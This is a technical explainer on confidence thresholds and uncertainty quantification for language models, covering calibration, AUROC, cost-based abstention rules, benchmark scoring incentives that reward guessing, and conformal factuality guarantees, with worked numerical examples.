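# Confidence thresholds and uncertainty quantification for deployed language models

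## Confidence, error rates and thresholds

A confidence threshold is a cut-off that decides which of a language model's statements reach the user. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue any text it is given. It produces false statements as fluently as true ones, so the wording gives readers little help in telling them apart. Engineers therefore give each statement a score, meant to rise with the chance that the statement is correct, and the system shows only statements that score high enough. Uncertainty quantification is the field that supplies these scores, along with statistical bounds on how often the statements shown are wrong. The idea of a machine that may decline to answer is much older than language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) wrote in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that it was 60 years old.

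Suppose someone asks a model for a short account of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the answer contains five claims, each a single statement that a reader can check as true or false on its own. The example below uses real facts with invented scores.

| Claim | Confidence score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1937 | 0.98 | yes |
| Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer | 0.94 | yes |
| Its main span measures 1,280 metres | 0.91 | yes |
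| That span was the world's longest until 1981 | 0.74 | no (until 1964) |
| Eleven workers died during construction | 0.62 | yes |

The number beside each claim is its confidence score. The reporting threshold is the score a claim must reach before the system reports it. With the threshold at 0.90, the system reports three claims, all of them correct, and withholds two, one of which is true. The answer rate, the share of claims the system reports, is 60%, and the error rate among reported claims is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raises the answer rate to 80%, but one of the four reported claims is false, so the error rate is 25%. With no threshold, the system reports all five claims and the error rate is 20%. The error rate is slightly higher with the 0.70 threshold than with none because the only claim it removes is true. A threshold removes errors only to the extent that false claims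 have the lowest scores.

For n claims with scores $s_i$, with $y_i = 1$ for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and with the threshold at τ, the two quantities are

$$\text{answer rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{error rate among reported claims} = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv call the share of inputs a system answers its coverage, and the error rate on those answers its selective risk. A stricter threshold usually lowers both, as their experiments with image classifiers show. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 79% of test images with an error rate of 0.9% under a strict threshold, and 96% with an error rate of 4.9% under a looser one. When confidence falls below the threshold, a system can withhold the claim, hedge it, or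 pass it to a person.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct claims above wrong ones. Neither implies the other. In an invented example, two scorers rate the same 100 claims, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong.

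| | Score given | Claims | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.70 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Scorer B | 0.99 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| | 0.90 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| | 0.80 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of calibration. It sorts claims into bins by score, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

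$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Scorer A has a single bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0, the best possible score. Scorer B is overconfident in every bin. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.225, so its confidence is 22.5 percentage points too high on average.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct claim has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting ties as half a win, so a coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The hundred claims give 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. Scorer A ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Scorer B gives the correct claim the higher score in 1,359 pairs and ties in 532, so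 its AUROC is (1,359 + 266) / 2,100, or 0.77.

A threshold is useless with scorer A, because any cut-off up to 0.70 reports all 100 claims, including 30 errors, and any higher cut-off reports none. With scorer B, a threshold of 0.95 reports 50 claims with an error rate of 10%, and a threshold of 0.85 reports 80 with an error rate of 21%. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the general point that the scores must rank claims coherently for a threshold to work, but they don't have to be true probabilities. A designer who wants at most one error in ten, and who takes B's 0.90 at face value, will report everything scored 0.90 or above and get one error in five. The designer has to choose the cut-off by counting errors on a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have already labelled right or wrong.

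The same labels can be used to correct B's confidence scores. Replacing 0.99 with 0.90, 0.90 with 0.60 and 0.80 with 0.35 reduces B's ECE to zero on these hundred claims and leaves its AUROC at 0.77. This is essentially the procedure that Guo and colleagues call histogram binning. It doesn't help A, which has only one confidence score to replace. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports overstatement like B's in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families, with high ECE alongside strong discrimination.

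Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, favour reporting calibration because AUROC ignores whether the scores match actual accuracy. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. They concede that a scorer can push ECE towards zero by always predicting average accuracy, as scorer A does, and they suggest the Brier score as a more robust measure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and only true probabilities minimise it. But on the hundred claims, A gets a Brier score of 0.21 and B gets 0.23. Lower is better, so A still comes out ahead even though it cannot separate correct claims from incorrect ones. B does better only after the relabelling, when its score falls to 0.16. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*,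 want evaluators to move away from ECE, and from AUROC as a lone summary, and to plot the whole curve of errors against correct answers lost. Their advice is better for setting thresholds. Calibration matters more when a person reads the confidence score directly or a designer computes the cut-off from it.

When a scorer separates correct from incorrect claims imperfectly, a threshold that removes errors also withholds correct claims. Scorer B at 0.95 withholds 25 of the 70 correct claims. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that cutting errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. In their review, published AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The loss figures come from simulated data,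 and the review draws on models that newer systems have overtaken, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, but the shape of the trade-off does not depend on either.

### Why a sentence's probability is not its chance of being true

The most obvious source for a confidence score is the model's own arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the steps, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out:

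$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the probability that it produces that exact string. This shrinks as the sentence gets longer, whether or not the sentence is true. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a sentence probability of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases.

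Wording is harder to correct for, because a model divides its probability among the many strings that can state the same fact. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even where they mean the same thing; Liang and colleagues give "10 cents" and "$0.10". Suppose a model is given the old puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. It puts 0.45 on "10 cents", 0.35 on "$0.10", 0.15 on "ten cents" and 0.05 on "5 cents". No single string reaches one half, although 95% of the probability lies on one meaning. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings fixes this, but it would show a model that is consistent and still wrong, since the ball costs 5 cents. Liang and colleagues show a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, repeatedly reaching the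 same incorrect result on a mathematics question.

String probability can still be a usable score, because a threshold needs only the ranking, but it can't be read as a percentage. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes this point about expected calibration error (ECE), which treats every score as a probability of correctness. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers spread, and verbal confidence is the figure the model states when asked. Neither has a more reliable scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates by AUROC alone because stated confidence is often miscalibrated and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

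### Missing knowledge and several acceptable answers

A model may spread probability over different meanings because it lacks the fact or because the question has more than one acceptable answer. The first kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, and more training data or a document search can reduce it. The second is called aleatoric, and it would remain even with more knowledge of the world. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert, where the probability spreads over camels, scorpions and other acceptable answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the question of what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers.

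*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which describes how varied the possible outputs to a question are, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer. When a model is asked to name a desert animal, its uncertainty can be high because many answers are possible, but high confidence in "camel" can still be justified. A threshold on a score that measures only how varied the outputs are will withhold "camel" despite that high confidence.

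Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 scoring methods on five models, using 539 questions written in three versions each: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They measured ranking quality on a scale where 0 means discarding answers at random and 1 means discarding them in the ideal order. Every method did worse when the questions weren't all single-answer. On the questions with several valid answers, semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and verbal confidence from 0.61 to 0.26. All methods also fell on the mixture that included vague questions, but partly because any answer to a vague question other than a request for clarification was marked wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues similarly found that the error rate rose with semantic entropy on clear questions but barely changed on ambiguous ones.

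The right response to uncertainty depends on its source. If the system lacks a fact, it should search for it or withhold the claim. If the question is vague, it should ask what the user meant, and if several answers are valid, it should give one. A system can't choose among these responses from a single confidence score. The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also isn't fixed. Goloburda and colleagues note that a clarifying question removes ambiguity, which makes that kind of uncertainty reducible.

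### Three senses of "adaptive"

A fixed threshold requires the same confidence score for a tourist's question about a bridge as for an engineer's. An adaptive threshold can require a higher score where an error would do more harm. The designer can express the stakes as penalties, one for a wrong answer and one for a withheld answer, or as a target error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a target error rate because meaningful penalties are often hard to specify. Their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

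The threshold can also vary with the type of question. A score of 0.8 may go with few errors on geography but many on drug doses, and a single threshold would then be too strict for geography and too lax for drug doses. Staliūnaitė and colleagues took a similar approach. They trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and the ranking of errors improved.

A threshold can also be adjusted over time as errors come to light. Users bring new topics, facts go out of date and the provider replaces the model, so a threshold that held errors to 5% in spring may not do so in autumn. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set a threshold from a labelled calibration set so that a stated error level holds on average. In its basic form, it relies on new cases resembling those in the calibration set.

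### What each kind of evidence can show

Geifman and El-Yaniv prove that their procedure keeps the error rate under a chosen target with a chosen probability, provided that labelled examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. No one can prove in advance that cases from future users will meet this condition.

Benchmark comparisons run many methods on the same questions to show which ranks errors best on those questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on trivia, school mathematics and biographies, and found that the leading method changed with the task and the model. Such comparisons can help a company choose a method, but they don't measure the error rate it will see on its own traffic.

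Some experiments read or alter a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Reading them can show whether a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones exists before any text appears. Altering the signal can show that the model uses it, if the answer changes as a result. Training experiments can show that a change in training causes an improvement, because the researcher compares the changed model with an otherwise identical one. Stress tests check whether the improvement holds outside the training material by keeping the scorer and threshold fixed while changing the topic, phrasing or language. They show how fast performance declines, but only under the changes tested.

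Tests of released models most closely reflect what users encounter, but they are also the hardest to interpret because outsiders often have no access to token probabilities or activations. Developers have that access but publish little. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figures in any. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They name one exception, the older GPT-4 technical report, which documented how training on human feedback affected that model's calibration.

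## How the cost of a wrong claim sets the threshold

Where to put a reporting threshold depends on how much harm a wrong claim does compared with the good a correct one does. Suppose a correct claim is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and silence is worth 0. If the system reports a claim that has probability p of being correct, the report is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average. That beats silence when

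$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a wrong claim does as much harm as a correct claim does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9, and at 99 times it is 0.99. Only the ratio of the harm c to the benefit b matters, so the designer can measure them in any shared unit. The threshold also implies a ratio. A designer who picks 0.9 has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that one wrong claim cancels out the benefit of nine correct ones.

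If a user who gets no answer loses s, the threshold for answering drops to (c − s)/(b + c), where b is the gain from a correct answer and c is the loss from a wrong one. With b = 1, c = 9 and s = 2, the threshold is 0.7.

C. K. Chow worked out the rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model, which assigns one loss to a misclassification and another to declining, and has the system decline whenever answering has the higher expected loss. In Dalitz's version, the machine rejects an input when every possible class has a probability below 1 − d, where d is the loss from declining if an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0. Declining gives up b, and a right report is worth b + c more than a wrong one, so d = b/(b + c) and 1 − d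 = c/(b + c), the threshold above. Dalitz also notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were known. A system built on a language model has only estimates, and the rule may not be optimal if those estimates contain errors.

### Adding review by a person

Many systems can also pass a doubtful claim to a person. Suppose a review costs r and the reviewer approves every correct claim and removes every wrong one. A review is then worth pb − r. Reporting directly is better than review when the expected harm, (1 − p)c, is smaller than r, which means p > 1 − r/c. Withholding is better than review when p < r/b. The claim should go to the reviewer when p is between these two cut-offs.

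With b = 1, c = 9 and r = 0.2, the system reports claims with confidence above about 0.98, withholds those below 0.2 and sends the rest to review.

| Chance of being correct | Report | Review | Withhold | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0 | report |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | review |
| 0.60 | −3.00 | 0.40 | 0 | review |
| 0.10 | −8.00 | −0.10 | 0 | withhold |

Without a reviewer, the same costs give a single threshold of 0.9, which lies inside the review band. With a reviewer, claims between 0.9 and 0.98 are checked before they reach the user, and so are claims between 0.2 and 0.9, which would otherwise be withheld. The band narrows as the review cost r rises, and it disappears when r reaches bc/(b + c), which is 0.9 here. Both cut-offs then equal the single threshold.

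A review band this wide can create a lot of work. After correction, the invented scorer B from the previous section gave 50 claims a score of 0.90, 30 claims 0.60 and 20 claims 0.35, so all 100 fall in the band. Reviewing them is worth 70 − 20 = 50, whereas using the single threshold is worth 0, because the 45 correct claims it reports add 45 and the five wrong ones subtract 45. If the reviewers can't read everything, r has to include the value of the other claims they could have checked in the same time.

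The review band also depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses one wrong claim in five, the band shrinks from 0.20–0.98 to about 0.71–0.97, because each missed claim still costs 9. If the reviewer instead replaces wrong claims with correct ones, the band widens. Review is then worth b − r at any score, so the system never needs to withhold a claim, and it reports directly above 0.98.

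### What miscalibration costs

These thresholds apply to the actual probability that a claim is correct, but a system has only a score. Suppose a system follows the 0.9 rule, where a correct claim gains the user b = 1 and an error loses c = 9, and it reports 100 claims scored 0.9. If the scores were accurate, 90 claims would be correct and the user would break even. If only 70 are correct, the user gains 70 from them and loses 270 from the 30 errors, ending up 200 worse off than if the system had reported nothing. A 70% chance of being correct justifies reporting a claim only if an error loses less than 2.33 times what a correct claim gains, so the system is in effect treating errors as about a quarter as harmful as they are.

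Underconfidence also causes losses, though they are harder to see. If claims scored 0.7 are correct 95% of the time, the system withholds them and gives up an average of 0.5 per claim.

Small calibration errors cause large losses when the stakes are high. At c = 99 the threshold is 0.99, and claims scored 0.99 that are correct 95% of the time lose 4 each on average. That is twice the loss per claim in the 0.9 example, even though the scores overstate accuracy by four percentage points instead of twenty.

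### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. The first half of their paper shows that a model trained to predict text will make some errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. The second half explains why such errors survive the later training that should remove them.

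Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the way tests are marked. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The penalty for a wrong answer, c, is therefore 0, so the threshold is also 0 and any chance of being correct justifies an answer. For example, a model that guesses strangers' birthdays will score about once in 365 tries, which is more than it would score by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such marking, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, because some answer always has a chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none.

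They then checked ten prominent benchmarks, drawn from four leaderboards. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats out of ten. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. The sample is small and hand-picked, but these benchmarks are among the ones that developers quote when they release a model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same incentive to guess in four benchmarks. It adds that even a blind guess scores better on average than declining on multiple-choice questions, while on open questions guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the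 answer.

### Stating the target in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) into the cost rule gives a threshold of exactly t. The expected score for answering shows the same thing:

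$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

When the confidence target is unstated, the penalty for wrong answers determines whether a model that often declines to answer scores higher than one that rarely does. With a stated target, a single model can score best at every target by changing how often it declines. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check it by comparing correct and wrong answers across targets, without asking the model to state a probability.

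The main example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the figures in the first three rows below for two of the company's models. The other rows show the scores after the penalties are applied to those figures, in points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
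| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, although it makes almost three times as many errors. The ranking reverses once the penalty for an error exceeds about 4% of the credit for a correct answer, so very few users would agree with the accuracy ranking. But when the newer model did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, and a program that always said "I don't know" would outscore both models if the penalty for an error equaled the credit for a correct answer.

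The comparison also complicates the claim that released models guess because of accuracy scores. Guessing provably maximises those scores, but the causal claim is an inference, and no one in this debate has tested it by training otherwise identical models under the two marking schemes for a whole development cycle. OpenAI released a model that declined half of the questions while the leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so the marking can't be the only influence on a developer.

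### The 2026 version and responses

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version that *Nature* published in April, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question that includes its own marking scheme an "open rubric". They also show that penalizing errors is equivalent, on a different scale, to giving 1 for a correct answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. The version that rewards abstaining is easier to explain. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

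A repeat of the SimpleQA comparison tested the models with and without a stated rubric. Without one, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and declined 63.2% of the questions, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and declined 2.6%. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had first scored lower because it left out guesses that accuracy scoring rewards, not because it knew less.

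A second experiment tested whether accuracy scoring discourages developers from adopting a fix in which a model answers twice and says it doesn't know if its answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues tried the fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose. Scores rose slightly with a stated penalty of 0 too, but this is weaker evidence because the procedure then picked the better of two answers and never declined. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the fix.

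After the 2025 paper, Kate Soule, a director of product management for IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful, as IBM Think reported. Yet such a model would score 0 and beat all four of these models under penalties of 3 and 9, where their scores are negative. The cost rule supports Soule's point wherever not answering has a cost, but a scheme that scores it as exactly 0 leaves that cost out. Reporting the answer rate beside the score would at least show when the top-scoring model answers few or no questions.

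*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies training on human preferences as another source of the incentive, besides benchmarks. People who rate answers often prefer a confident, fluent one to a hedged one, and the reward model trained on their ratings learns to score answers the same way. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not change those ratings.

Adoption has so far been partial. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets the threshold at 0.5, which they consider arguably better than 0 but not right for every use. A training reward of +1 for correct answers, −1 for errors and 0 for abstentions also sets the threshold at 0.5, as *TIAR* (2026) derives. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that users cannot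 adjust a preference fixed in training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative that trains models to decline or to flag doubtful claims according to a risk preference the user sets.

### Who sets the costs

A benchmark's examiner can choose any penalty for a wrong answer as long as the instructions state it. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept targets that are somewhat arbitrary or even random. This is reasonable for an exam that tests whether a model adjusts to the stated penalty. A company that deploys a system cannot choose its threshold arbitrarily, because the threshold determines which errors reach people.

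Published guidance doesn't specify a threshold. According to the *Nature* version, OpenAI's rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. In the notation used here, this means b and c are both above zero, so the threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A single value of c may not fit even one application. Kalai and colleagues note that a false figure for an elevator's capacity limit matters far more than a made-up expansion of an acronym, and that overstating the limit is especially dangerous. Two wrong answers to the same question can therefore do very different amounts of harm, and a confidence score doesn't show which one the model is about to give.

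Users of one system can also disagree about c. Suppose a tourist and an engineer both ask about bridges, and an error costs the tourist 1 and the engineer 4. Their thresholds should be 0.5 and 0.8. Scorer B's corrected scores give these values per 100 claims:

| | Strict: report only claims at 0.90 | Loose: also report claims at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist (c = 1) | 40 | 46 |
| Engineer (c = 4) | 25 | −5 |

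If the company must choose one threshold for everyone, it maximizes total value by basing that threshold on the average cost of a wrong claim, c. With equal numbers of tourists and engineers, the average c is 2.5, the threshold is about 0.71, and the strict policy gives more total value. With nine tourists to every engineer, the average c is 1.3, the threshold falls to about 0.57, and the loose policy gives more. A threshold that is best on average can therefore harm the minority with the most at stake. Here, switching from the strict policy to the loose one gains each tourist 6, but each engineer goes from a useful system to one that is worse than a system that never answers.

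Asking users to state a confidence threshold would avoid this, but the *Nature* version acknowledges that people rarely include one in a question. The operator would have to infer the stakes from the product, the account or the wording, and inferring them wrongly has the same effect as a miscalibrated score. If the operator assumes a penalty of 1 for an error when the correct penalty is 4, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

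### Why a stated target needs informative confidence

A target sets the threshold for answering but doesn't help the model determine which answers meet it. In the example of the two invented scorers from the previous section, with a target of 0.75 and a loss of 3 points per error, the system needs both discrimination and calibration to score better than it would by withholding every claim. Scorer A is perfectly calibrated but gives all 100 claims 0.70, so the system withholds them all and scores 0. Scorer B, before correction, gives every claim at least 0.80, so the system reports all 100 and scores 70 − 90 = −20. After correction, the system reports only the 50 best claims and scores 45 − 15 = 30.

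*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) similarly divides the requirements: abstention has to be an available reply, the threshold has to apply to the probability of being correct, and the model has to have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it. A rise in abstention alone doesn't show that these conditions hold. In Moon's tests of small open models, raising the stated threshold hardly changed how often they abstained.

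A model's self-reported confidence is often not a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) finds that models usually report less confidence in their hallucinated answers than in their correct ones, but that both figures are often high. For one DeepSeek configuration, the two averages were nearly identical, so a threshold of 0.9 would remove correct and false answers at about the same rate.

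The SimpleQA rerun is more encouraging, because GPT-5-mini tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. When free to decline, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it attempted a further 62% of the questions, but its accuracy across all questions rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Assuming its other answers stayed about as accurate, it was right on roughly 9% of the extra ones. Yet at 43%, even the answers it chose to give would lose points overall at a target of 0.5.

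## Thresholds calibrated on labelled answers

A designer who can't trust the scores as probabilities can still choose a cut-off that keeps errors low on a calibration set of labelled answers. Some of the apparent success will be luck, because a few hundred answers are a small sample of what users ask. Conformal prediction and related methods calculate how much stricter the cut-off has to be to allow for this.

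Statisticians developed the basic version, split conformal prediction, to put ranges around predicted numbers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A statistician fits a prediction model to half of the past patients and measures how far off its predictions are for the other half. If the second half has 99 patients, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin. The doctor quotes the prediction plus or minus that margin, and the range contains the patient's real outcome with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor, but the range is wider.

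### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the same idea to text. A wide range is compatible with many outcomes, and a vague or short answer is compatible with many states of the world, so deleting claims from an answer does the job of widening the range. Their method, conformal factuality, has five steps:

1. Collect n questions with the model's answers, and split each answer into claims.
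2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. Have people label every claim true or false.
4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is true.
5. Sort these n thresholds and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest for all future answers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

In the Golden Gate example from the first section, the only false claim has a score of 0.74, so the lowest safe threshold is just above 0.74. That threshold also removes the true claim scored 0.62. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so its safe threshold is the lowest possible. If an answer has a false claim scored 0.97, its safe threshold is above 0.97, regardless of the other claims' scores.

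With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the designer takes the 90th smallest safe threshold. If that is 0.93, the system reports only claims that score above 0.93.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims, score the claims and merge the ones that were kept into readable text. Their best practical score came from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim.

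### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses only the ranks of the safe thresholds. Suppose the new question and the 99 labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown but equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 values. There is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at or below the threshold the designer chose and the filter removes every false claim.

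For any n, with $r_{(k)}$ the k-th smallest safe threshold among the labelled answers and no ties,

$$P\bigl(r_{\text{new}} \le r_{(k)}\bigr) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The actual rate exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the threshold is barely stricter than it needs to be. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. Even random scores would satisfy it, but they would delete far more true claims. The argument does require exchangeability, so it fails if users ask different kinds of questions from the labelled ones, because the new answer is then no longer equally likely to have each rank.

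The method is useless when the calibration set is too small. With eight labelled answers and α = 0.1, the formula gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight values. The only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite, so the system withholds everything. With nine answers, the threshold is the highest of the nine values, so a single confident error can set it for every later answer. With n labelled answers, a finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1). A 99% guarantee therefore takes at least 99 labelled answers and a 99.9% guarantee at least 999, so the applications with the highest stakes need the most labelling.

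### What the guarantee covers

Conformal factuality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, a filtered answer contains no false claims. The guarantee applies to the answer as a whole, not to each claim. If an answer keeps ten claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false. A 90% guarantee on long answers can therefore require claims to be right about 99% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a weaker version in which only a chosen fraction of the remaining claims must be true, but they found that it gained little.

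The probability is an average over both questions and possible calibration sets, but a company will usually have just one calibration set. With 99 labelled answers, the rate a threshold achieves has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 999, the standard deviation is about 1 point. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 labelled answers per dataset in half 1,000 times, setting a threshold on one half and checking it on the other. The average closely matched the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each threshold was checked on only 25 answers.

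A claim counts as false if the labeller marked it false. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, after finding many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. They counted subjective statements as correct.

An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. A system that deletes everything therefore meets the guarantee at any level, so the share of claims it keeps matters as much as the error level. On short biographies, filtering raised the share of GPT-4 answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, filtering had to delete a quarter of the claims to gain about 15 percentage points, while a similar gain on mathematics problems required deleting a tenth. Each figure comes from 50 questions and an outdated model.

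### Limiting the error rate among reported answers

A guarantee that counts withheld answers as successes can hide a high error rate among the answers users read. Suppose a system receives 100 questions that each need a single claim. It withholds 80 answers and reports 20, of which 10 are wrong. Ninety of the 100 outputs contain no false claim, so the system meets a 90% guarantee even though half of the reported answers are wrong. For single-claim answers, the guarantee only limits the error rate among reported answers to at most α divided by the fraction of questions answered, which is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 here.

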